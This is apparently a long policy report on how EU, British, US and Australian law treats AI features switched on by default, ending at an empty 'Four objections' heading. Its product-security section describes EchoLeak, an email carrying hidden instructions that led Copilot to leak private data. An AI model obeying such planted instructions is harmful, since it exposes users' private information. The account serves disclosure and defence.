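The Council of the European Union's (2022) published version of the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and makes it available to the public at its users' request. Instagram, X and TikTok are examples. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, and returns results "in any format". The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The designated service then has extra duties, which the Commission itself supervises.

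An AI feature inside a very large service doesn't need its own designation to be covered, because the company has to assess the risks of its "service and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". AI Overviews appear on Google's results pages, so it would be hard to argue that they are not part of the search engine.

Many other default-on features fall outside these definitions. Apple's notification summaries, Recall and the AI tools in a word processor don't publish users' posts or search the web. Messaging apps are a harder case. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. A chatbot button among someone's private chats may therefore not be subject to rules that would apply to the same chatbot in a public feed.

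### Chatbots with search

The act predates ChatGPT, and its definitions fit chatbots awkwardly. A chatbot that only generates text doesn't search websites or publish what its users write. But ChatGPT can now search the web, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

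OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no search, so the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is not yet clear whether the duties extend to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system. Even if it doesn't count, they think OpenAI will have to examine how its model selects, ranks and cites sources.

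Another chatbot with search would become a very large search engine only if it reached 45 million users and received its own designation.

### Article 25: manipulative design

Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A company can break this rule by accident, because the preamble describes these practices as distorting people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

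The preamble's examples include "default settings that are very difficult to change". It also states that companies may still offer their users new services. A platform that turned on an AI feature, told all its users and provided one obvious switch would therefore probably comply. A company would face more legal risk if it hid the switch, split it into several, or kept asking people to enable a feature they had already refused.

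Article 25 does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. Muse Image drew on people's photos, which are personal data, so a complaint about its default would probably have to start with data protection law. Article 25 also applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover AI Overviews, which are part of a search engine, even though users can't turn them off.

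In late 2025 the Commission issued the first penalty under the act, fining X €120 million over its interface. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that regulators objected to the "deceptive design practices" behind X's blue checkmarks, which they thought could expose users to scams. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. Even if the Commission wins, the status of defaults would remain open, because a misleading badge is quite different from an AI feature that works as described but is on by default.

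### Articles 27 and 38: recommender settings

The act defines a recommender system as software that a platform uses to suggest information or determine its order or prominence. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the content appears.

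Article 38 also requires very large services to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The Commission applies this article to both very large platforms and very large search engines.

These rules help people when an AI model orders their feed based on their past behaviour. They do much less for people who don't want AI-written text. Article 38 gives users a right to a version without profiling, but that version can still include AI. Google, for example, could base a summary only on the words a person has just typed and show such summaries to everyone. Article 38 also doesn't require the version without profiling to be the default.

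It is also uncertain whether writing a summary counts as recommending. The software selects sources and puts its answer above the other results, which resembles ranking, but it also produces text that doesn't appear in any of those sources.

### Articles 34 and 35: risk assessment and mitigation

Articles 34 and 35 apply to very large search engines as well as platforms, so they are the main provisions for AI Overviews. Article 34 requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. The risks fall into four groups:

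- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism and consumer protection
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and harm connected with gender-based violence

A company must also assess these risks before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them. This is the closest the act comes to a rule about rollouts. But the article doesn't define how large an impact must be to count as critical, so the company makes the first judgement.

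According to the preamble, companies should consider how severe and how likely a harm is, for instance by asking how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. A default can change the number of people affected. Suppose a platform with 60 million EU users adds AI health summaries, and each year one in 10,000 people who have them acts on a dangerous mistake. If 5% of users turn the summaries on, about 300 people a year would do so. If the summaries start on and 95% of users keep them, about 5,700 would. An assessment based only on the model's error rate would treat the two launches as equally risky.

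Article 35 requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. These can include changing its interface, testing its algorithms or giving users more information. To reduce the risk of false health summaries, for example, a company could make summaries opt-in, improve the model or stop showing summaries for medical searches. The company chooses which measures to take, but the Commission can object if they are inadequate.

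Neither article is meant to settle individual disputes. A pattern of wrong advice about medicines might be a systemic risk, but Dana's missed appointment would not be, even if a very large platform had written the summary.

The Commission has begun to apply these articles to ordinary interface design. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". It suggested that TikTok redesign the app, and TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission announced a further preliminary finding, on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

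These cases matter for AI defaults because the Commission objects to how a feature works for everyone who opens the app, not to any particular video. But the harm at issue is compulsive use, so the Commission would have to argue separately that automatic display leads people to believe false things, and there is less direct evidence for that.

Companies also have to do the assessment properly. In a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, the European Commission criticised how Meta had assessed scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, a risk that had stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now reply, but if the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

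### The guidelines on minors

The clearest official text on AI defaults concerns children. Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their safety and privacy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) describe what those measures should be.

In paragraph 57, the Commission cites Willis, among others, as evidence that "users tend not to change their default settings". It calls these settings "crucial in driving behaviour" and concludes that minors' accounts should start with the safest ones. For example, location tracking, video autoplay and push notifications should be off. Platforms should make sure the defaults remain effective after updates, and should not encourage minors to loosen them.

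Paragraph 61 deals with AI features, including chatbots and filters. Its recommendations cover most of the decisions a company makes when it ships one:

- **Starting state:** AI features should not be "activated automatically".
- **Prominence:** platforms should not display chatbots prominently, suggest them as contacts or group them with people the minor knows. They should not nudge minors towards using them either.
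- **Switching off:** a feature should be easy to turn off, and it should be clear when it is still on. Minors and their guardians should both be able to opt out of chatbots.
- **Launch:** a platform should assess the risks to minors before it makes an AI feature available to them at all.

Platforms should also warn minors that AI output can be wrong or misleading, and keep the warning accessible throughout the conversation. Google's general notice about AI Overviews has a similar message, but under the guidelines, platforms should provide both a warning and a safe default.

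Meta placed its chatbot prominently in WhatsApp, which is close to what the guidelines advise against for minors, although the guidelines probably do not apply to private chats.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025) describes following the guidelines as voluntary, and adds that a platform that follows them all could still breach Article 28. However, the Commission has committed to using them as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" when it judges compliance. A platform that switched on a chatbot for 14-year-olds could argue that it protected them in some other way, but it would have to persuade the Commission or, eventually, the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what Article 28 means.

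The guidelines still apply to a platform that bans minors in its terms of service but does little to keep them out. The Commission also wants platforms to give protective settings to anyone who isn't logged in, because that person could be a child. For these settings, it refers mainly to its recommendations on account settings, which are in a different part of the guidelines from its advice about AI features.

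The guidelines do not apply to search engines, which creates some odd results:

| Feature | Article 25 | Guidelines on minors | Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot in Instagram's public app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | No | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT's search function | No | No | By January 2027 |
| Apple's notification summaries | No | No | No |

A 15-year-old therefore has more protection from a chatbot inside a social network than from an AI Overview or ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI must still consider minors in their risk assessments, but nobody has published comparable advice on which features those services should switch off.

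### TikTok Lite

The Commission has once forced a company to withdraw a new feature, in a case that did not involve AI. In April 2024 TikTok released a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme let users earn points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends, and exchange the points for gift cards. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, including addiction among children.

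The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and said it was considering suspending the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August, TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a replacement that would get around that promise. The Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case 105 days after opening it.

The TikTok case shows that the duty to assess risks before a launch can have quick results. But because TikTok settled, the Commission never had to decide whether the programme was likely to have a critical impact or whether TikTok had broken the law. Google or Meta could not tell from the case whether a new AI summary needs its own assessment. TikTok's commitments remain in force, and breaking them could lead to a fine.

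### Grok on X

The proceedings over Grok, the chatbot built into X, could settle that question. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress or sexualise real people, including children, in photos. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The case was still unresolved in early December.

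None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. He wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave out integrated services as they please.

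That ruling would matter for every company that adds a chatbot to an existing platform. If X could treat Grok as a separate product, it could place the chatbot in front of all its users without examining the two together.

Still, Grok generated the images only when someone wrote a prompt. As with Muse Image, it was the people in the photos who had no say. And because sexual images of children are plainly illegal, a decision against X might not show how the Commission would treat a summary that is lawful but wrong.

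A ban on AI "nudification" tools under the AI Act, a separate EU law, took effect the week Vergnolle was writing. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best response when the Commission has not yet fully enforced existing rules.

### AI Overviews

In September 2025, German media groups and campaigners complained about Google's AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's DSA regulator (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). They believed the Commission should take up the case, according to heise's *AI summaries*.

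One of the groups, the research and campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected specifically to the rollout of the summaries "as a default". It argued in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that Google should have assessed the risks first, and complained that nobody outside the company knew whether or how it had. The act requires companies to keep the documents behind their assessments and give them to the Commission on request. It does not require them to publish an assessment before a launch, so Google may have complied without AlgorithmWatch being able to tell.

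AlgorithmWatch had also found several summaries in which Olaf Scholz was still Germany's chancellor. Summaries on political topics later became rarer in its tests. AlgorithmWatch suggested the complaint might have been the reason, but acknowledged there could be others.

The organisation then used another part of the act, which lets researchers request internal data from very large services to study systemic risks. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page. Agarwal and Sen measured something similar in an experiment with about a thousand Americans on desktop computers, but Google's records could be used to measure it for millions of Europeans, including those on phones. In September 2026 Vermeulen and Lemoine described this investigation as under way.

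The German complaint does not appear to have led to DSA proceedings against Google. The EU is investigating AI Overviews in an antitrust case, according to the Business Recorder's *Google hit by European publishers' complaint to EU over AI Overviews*, but that case concerns Google's market power, not its risk assessments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that French publishers submitted evidence to the investigation in October.

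Germany's media regulators have moved faster under national law. In July 2026 they decided that AI Overviews are Google's own content and objected that the summaries' prominence makes ordinary links less visible. According to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*, they also concluded that the summaries are not covered by the DSA's liability exemption, which generally protects platforms from responsibility for what their users post. Google plans to appeal.

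Google's AI Overviews may fall outside the DSA's liability exemption, which protects companies that pass on or store other people's information, but they are still subject to its duty to assess risks. That duty covers the whole design of a very large service, including text that the company's software writes. Google could therefore be liable for a false summary and also have to show that it had considered the risk of false summaries in advance.

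### Why is there a rule for minors and not for adults?

This is partly because Article 28 gives the Commission a specific power to issue guidelines on protecting minors, and the act's preamble suggests designing services with the highest level of safety for them by default. There is no similar passage about adults, for whom the preamble's only objection is to defaults that are very hard to change.

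The Commission's reasoning in paragraph 57, however, refers to users in general, not only children. Most of the evidence on defaults comes from adults, as does most of the experimental evidence on overreliance, including the experiments with meals, faces and films. The evidence that people accept too many of an AI system's mistakes is therefore strongest for adults, whom no rule covers. The Commission encourages platforms to adopt the guidelines for everyone, partly because a service that is safer for all users is also safer for minors.

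Turning AI features off by default for everyone would also avoid the errors of age checks, because the platform wouldn't need to know anyone's age to choose the right default. If 10 million minors use a platform and its software misclassifies 5% of them as adults, 500,000 minors get the adult settings.

However, a rule for minors gives up some benefits on behalf of people whom the law doesn't expect to make every decision for themselves. Adults can normally make that trade-off on their own, and many would lose something useful if the rule covered them. The guidelines also do not define "AI features". If regulators applied the term literally to adults, it could cover automatic captions and translation, which some people depend on and few would think to look for in a menu.

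The guidelines also respond to dangers such as grooming, compulsive use and commercial manipulation. An adult who believes a wrong AI summary of parking rules faces a different problem, and switching off every AI feature would be too broad a solution.

Mozilla's opt-out figures don't show whether adults leave AI features on because they want them or because they have never noticed the setting. If most have never noticed it, the argument for protecting minors applies almost as strongly to them.

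The Commission could extend its advice without a new law. Article 35 allows it to issue guidelines on specific risks for very large platforms and search engines after a public consultation. These could cover AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search function, which the guidelines on minors do not cover. But they would have to address a systemic risk, such as false medical information, and could not simply recommend that all AI features be off by default.

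## How do privacy, consumer, competition and product-security rules treat defaults?

Before a company turns on an AI feature for everyone, it has to consider other laws besides the Digital Services Act. Suppose an email service adds an AI assistant to every account overnight, raises the subscription price and gives the assistant the most prominent place on the screen. A privacy regulator would ask whether the assistant needs to read everyone's messages. A consumer regulator would ask whether customers knew they could keep the old plan, and a competition authority whether rival assistants can still reach those customers. A security regulator would check whether the assistant gives attackers a new way in.

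Even if the company satisfied three of these regulators, the fourth could still fine it. None of them would need to know how many customers believe a wrong summary to decide whether the company broke the rules. The EU's AI Act mentions the problem of people believing wrong output, but the relevant article doesn't apply yet and won't cover most consumer features.

### Privacy

Since 2018, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required organisations to make sure that, by default, they process only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

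This limits the data a feature uses, not whether the feature is on by default. A tool that summarises an email has to read that email, but it may not need the rest of the mailbox. How much data it may use therefore depends largely on how the company defines the purpose. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific because a broad one such as "improving your inbox" could justify using almost any data, while "summarising the open message" would justify using very little.

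The company also needs a legal ground for using the data. If it relies on consent, it can't infer it from silence. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. But a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, as Meta did when it trained AI on public posts. In that case, an opt-out arrangement can be lawful.

Regulators have enforced Article 25. Ireland's data protection authority fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, in both cases partly because children's accounts were public by default. Neither case involved an AI assistant.

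The best-known privacy suit over an AI default was filed in November 2025, when users sued Google in a federal court in California. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* reports their claim that people had to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet until about 10 October, when Google "secretly" turned it on for everyone. They sued mainly under a 1967 California law against wiretapping.

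Google denies wrongdoing. That November, it told reporters that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use the content of people's Gmail to train its Gemini model. The disputed setting, "smart features", lets Google use a person's messages and activity to run personalised tools. Gmail had smart features long before Gemini, and the setting now also covers Gemini tools such as email summaries. Because Google can add tools to an existing setting, someone who accepted suggested replies years ago might find an AI assistant in their inbox even though nobody changed the setting.

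Google's help pages list the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan as places where smart features are off by default. The GDPR is probably part of the reason, though it doesn't explain why Japan is on the list. Google can evidently run the same service with either default.

On 7 July 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit, *Thele v. Google*. According to the lawyer Vivian Wen, the complaint described what Gemini "could have" learned from people's messages but did not identify any data Gemini had actually used. The judge noted that the users had not seen targeted adverts or personalised suggestions based on their data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported a new complaint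 on 18 August, the latest known step in the case.

The ruling makes an AI default hard to challenge in an American federal court on privacy grounds. Users rarely know what a program read, because the records are on the company's servers. The judge also refused to consider an order against future tracking, partly because the users could end the risk by turning the feature off. The two people who sued knew about the setting, but many users have never heard of it and so wouldn't know to turn it off. A European regulator enforcing Article 25 doesn't have to find someone the default has harmed.

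### Consumer law

Consumer law deals mainly with what sellers tell people about a product and its price, but the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive also has a rule about paid defaults. Under Article 22, if a seller preselects a paid extra and the buyer doesn't untick it, the buyer can claim the money back. An airline, for example, can't rely on a preselected box to sell travel insurance.

That rule gives less protection when a company builds AI into its main product and raises its price, because there is no separate extra to untick. Microsoft did roughly this with Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. In Australia, the yearly price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179 once they included Copilot, according to Neilson (2025), *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*.

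The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly telling about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* argues that this was false or misleading because subscribers could also choose a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. The regulator says subscribers saw that plan only if they began to cancel.

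The increases were A$50 and A$40, so 2.7 million subscribers would pay between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year if they all renewed at the full price. Only part of this would be due to the missing information, because some subscribers wanted Copilot. If 60% would have picked the Classic plan if they had seen it, their loss would be between A$65 million and A$81 million a year.

Microsoft apologised to subscribers in November 2025 and offered refunds to those who moved to the Classic plan. The share who accepted would help show how many had never wanted Copilot, though it would miss those who didn't want it but ignored the email. The case went to the Federal Court, which does not appear to have published a judgment.

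Even if the ACCC wins, Microsoft could keep Copilot on by default, because the ACCC alleges that the company hid the plan without Copilot. The ACCC would have had a much weaker case if Microsoft had shown the two plans side by side with the Copilot plan preselected. A consumer regulator may have little to object to when a company adds an AI feature at no extra charge, unless the company misdescribes it.

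The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would update EU consumer law. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design, personalised advertising and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. AI features that are on by default were not a main topic, so the act would probably apply to them only indirectly, for instance when a company hides the off switch or bundles them into a subscription to raise its price. The plan creates no duties until the European Parliament and the EU's member states agree on a text.

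### Competition: who gets to be the default?

Competition authorities worry that a powerful company will use a default in one market to win another. For them, an accurate assistant can be as much of a problem as an inaccurate one, because people may stay with it and never try a rival's.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms. Under Article 6(3), a gatekeeper must let people easily change any defaults on its operating system, browser or virtual assistant that steer them to its own products. It must also let them uninstall most apps, and some of its products must show a screen for choosing a search engine or browser.

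The act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but it predates today's chatbots. Houthoff's *A rare show of force*, a note from a Dutch law firm, says that AI assistants don't yet fall squarely within the act's scope. Article 6(3) also does little about AI Overviews, because people who switch their default search engine to avoid Google's summaries also give up its ordinary results.

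The Georgetown University research institute KGI (2026) told the British competition regulator that choice screens had not changed European markets on their own. That fits the small effect Allcott and colleagues estimated for a choice screen in Chrome.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine. His September 2025 remedies also cover the Gemini app, to stop Google from doing the same with chatbots. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals to distribute Gemini or require phone makers to install it as a condition of getting Google's app store. It can still pay for Gemini to be the default, though a later order limits such deals to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026. KGI cites critics who think the remedies are too weak because the payments can continue.

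For phone buyers, the main change is that manufacturers are free to offer another assistant alongside Gemini, though Gemini may still open first. The remedies also leave AI Overviews in place on Google's results pages.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

The Italian case against Meta is the closest that a competition authority has come to challenging an AI default itself. In March 2025, Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp, displaying it prominently although users hadn't asked for it. In July, the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing its dominance in messaging by "imposing" a second product on the same customers. The authority's *A576* (2025) also identified a risk that users would become locked in, since the chatbot's answers may improve as it learns about them.

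After the case opened, Meta added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" command, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper. In October it also introduced new terms for businesses that would shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp from January 2026.

Regulators acted faster on the second change than on the first. In December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month and, on 9 June 2026, ordered Meta to restore free access for competing assistants, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta said it would appeal.

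Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that a fee it later introduced gave them real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

These orders protect rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp, but the Meta AI button stays in place and users in Italy still can't remove it. The Italian investigation into preinstallation and prominence could change that. It was due to finish by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Italy antitrust watchdog may curb Meta as WhatsApp AI probe widens* (2025), and no final decision appears to have been published.

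A legal analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, calls the preinstallation case a fairly clear-cut abuse. But being present in an app does not guarantee that a chatbot will win the market. The regulator's theory depends partly on the claim that people are reluctant to change their habits. The search engine experiment gives this some support, but its participants used one default search engine at a time. Someone with Meta AI in WhatsApp can keep ChatGPT on the same phone and may barely notice the Meta AI button. Figures on how many WhatsApp users have stopped using another chatbot, or never tried one, would be better evidence than the number who have pressed the button.

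### Britain gives websites a choice

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose rules on how the company behaves. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, lets websites keep their pages out of Google's AI features without disappearing from ordinary search results.

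The CMA thought publishers had too little control over how Google used their pages in its AI. Google must now let them refuse the use of their pages for training, including fine-tuning an existing Google model, and for grounding, which means giving the model a web page to base its answer on. Google may not demote a site in the ordinary results for refusing. It must also credit its sources clearly and show publishers how often people see and click their links in AI answers.

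Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding. It had objected that page-level controls would require it to reread websites repeatedly and could make the service confusing and inconsistent for users. The CMA had seen no evidence that the controls would require more crawling, and noted that Google already offered page-level controls for other purposes. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the new controls worldwide.

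The CMA's requirement is itself an opt-out. Google can use a page unless its owner acts, though some publishers wanted Google to ask permission first. If website owners respond to defaults as employees do with pension plans, many small sites will stay in without having decided to. Others may stay in reluctantly. Several respondents warned that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers won't dare to leave them. The CMA has promised to monitor how many publishers use the controls and to consider further measures, including on payment, if necessary.

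None of this gives readers a way to turn the summaries off. They may benefit from clearer credits, which the CMA hopes will help them check what they read. But people rarely click the sources cited in a summary, so clearer links may not lead many more of them to check. Readers could be worse off if reliable sites withdraw and Google builds its summaries from the sites that remain.

The CMA relied partly on a power to regulate how Google presents "options or default settings". It used this power to help publishers make informed decisions, and could in principle use it to help search users do the same.

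In September the CMA consulted on a separate proposal to make Chrome show a search choice screen that people can't skip, on desktop computers and iPhones. The screen would have 12 slots, some of which could go to AI assistants, and the plan includes a "test-drive" of at least a week, according to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026). The test-drive may matter more than the screen, because in the search engine experiment Google users were much more likely to choose Bing after a two-week trial.

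Wraight (2026) reports in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still analysing the responses on 5 November. If the rule goes ahead, people who dislike AI summaries could pick a search engine without them. Others could choose an AI assistant and would then see more AI output than before. The CMA would count either outcome as a success if people had chosen freely, because it aims to promote competition rather than caution about AI.

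### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and the risk they pose. It has no general rule on whether an AI feature may be on by default, but three of its provisions are relevant.

The first is a ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An ordinary preselected switch is very unlikely to meet all these conditions. A chatbot that used false claims to talk people out of turning it off might come closer.

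Article 50 of the EU AI Act, on disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with some exceptions. The 2026 amendments gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the marks for systems already on the market, a deadline that has now passed.

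Disclosure would have helped Dana, the tenant who may have thought that the letting agent wrote the email summary's wording. A machine-readable mark might not have, because it is meant for software to detect. Knowing that an answer comes from AI also doesn't stop people from accepting it. Participants in the experiments on meals and faces knew the advice came from AI and still followed many of its mistakes.

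Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware of a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, and to disregard the output or stop the system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. EU law addresses overreliance in Article 14, but companies don't have to comply with that article yet.

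Most default-on features will remain outside the article even then. An AI Overview is not high-risk merely because someone asks it about a medicine. Software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a general word processor that summarises the same CVs may not be, because its maker did not intend it for recruitment. A hurried manager could still rely on either. No published enforcement decision under the AI Act appears to concern a default.

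Article 14 also does not require proof that people catch mistakes. A company can make overseers aware of overreliance without measuring how many wrong outputs they accept. In Anthropic's study, testers approved dangerous commands, which suggests that a formal chance to refuse may achieve little.

### Product security

Regulators treat defaults as a safety property most clearly in security law, and the reason is cheap devices sold with factory passwords. In 2016, malware called Mirai broke into cameras and routers by trying about 60 common username and password combinations, and at its peak it controlled some 600,000 devices. Many owners never changed the passwords, although they could have.

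Since 29 April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet. Each device must either come with its own password, which can't be easy to guess from another device's, or require the owner to set one. A warning in the manual to change a shared password does not satisfy the rule. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue.

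From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell most hardware and software with a "secure by default configuration", unless the product is custom-made for a business buyer who agrees otherwise. Manufacturers must also, from then, limit the ways an attacker could get in. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

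A secure default can mean that a feature starts on. Where automatic security updates are suitable, the act requires them to be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. The aim is to give the safer setting to users who never open the settings menu.

AI assistants create security risks of this kind because they read text that strangers can write. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could follow those instructions and leak private data, even if the recipient had never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. A flaw like this in a default-on assistant exposes everyone who has the assistant, including people who don't know it reads their mail.

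Microsoft's first plan for Recall would also have been hard to defend under the new act, because the feature would have been on for everyone and kept its screenshots in a largely readable store.

There is some evidence that secure defaults work, though little of it comes from the laws themselves. No published study appears to isolate the effect of the British password ban, which covers new products and leaves millions of old ones in use. The better evidence comes from Microsoft's own changes:

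- Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using its "security defaults", which include a second login step, suffered 80% fewer account break-ins than its customers overall. Microsoft was assessing its own product, and organisations that keep such settings may differ from the rest.
- In the same year, Microsoft began to block macros, small programs inside Office documents, by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in email attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Part of the fall came before the block reached most users, probably because attackers had read the announcement.

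Proofpoint also found that the attackers moved to other file types, so successful attacks must have fallen by less than two-thirds. As with pensions and organ donation, the default probably changed the final outcome less than it changed what it directly controlled.

### The same default under each law

The table leaves out the Digital Services Act and product liability.

| Body of law | Harm it looks for | Rule on defaults | AI case | Status, early December 2026 |
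|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (GDPR) | Needless use of personal data | Process only necessary data by default | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, under US law | Dismissed in July; new complaint filed by August |
| Consumer law | Misleading offers and unwanted payments | No charging for preselected extras (EU) | Copilot in Microsoft 365, under Australian law | In court; no judgment reported |
| Competition (EU and Italy) | Rivals shut out, users locked in | Gatekeepers must let users change certain defaults | Meta AI in WhatsApp | Access orders in place; preinstallation undecided |
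| Competition (US) | Protection of a monopoly | No exclusive deals for Gemini; paid defaults allowed | *US v. Google* | Both sides appealed |
| Competition (UK) | Weak bargaining position of websites | Websites can opt out of AI search features | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Mostly in force since 3 December |
| AI Act | Manipulation, hidden AI, overreliance | No general rule | None reported | Oversight duties start in December 2027 |
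| Product security | Break-ins and data theft | Products must start in a secure state | EchoLeak in Copilot | Flaw fixed; EU rule applies from December 2027 |

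## Should regulators treat AI defaults as a safety decision, and what would a rule contain?

Security law already treats some defaults as a safety matter, and it requires some features, such as automatic security updates, to be on by default. Treating AI defaults the same way would mean that a company has to consider who could be harmed before choosing whether a feature starts on or off, and be able to show a regulator its reasons.

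Meta's Instagram image tool helped make this a public debate. In July 2026, *Opt in or opt out?*, from the American public radio programme Here & Now, described consumers as wondering whether AI features should be opt-in rather than opt-out.

### The case for

A default affects how many people encounter an AI system's mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. Many of those people don't notice that the feature is on, so a warning or an off switch does little for them. REI's marketing staff missed a default in their own advertising account, and nearly everyone in the Google experiment failed to notice that AI summaries had disappeared from their search results.

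A default is also much easier to change than a model's error rate. Microsoft made Recall opt-in within weeks, but redesigning its security took months.

Several organisations hold versions of this view. AlgorithmWatch objected to Google turning on AI Overviews by default without publishing a risk assessment. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted Meta's use of people's photos to be opt-in. The European Commission goes furthest, advising platforms not to activate any AI feature automatically for minors. None of these positions would require every AI feature to be off by default for adults.

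### Four objections

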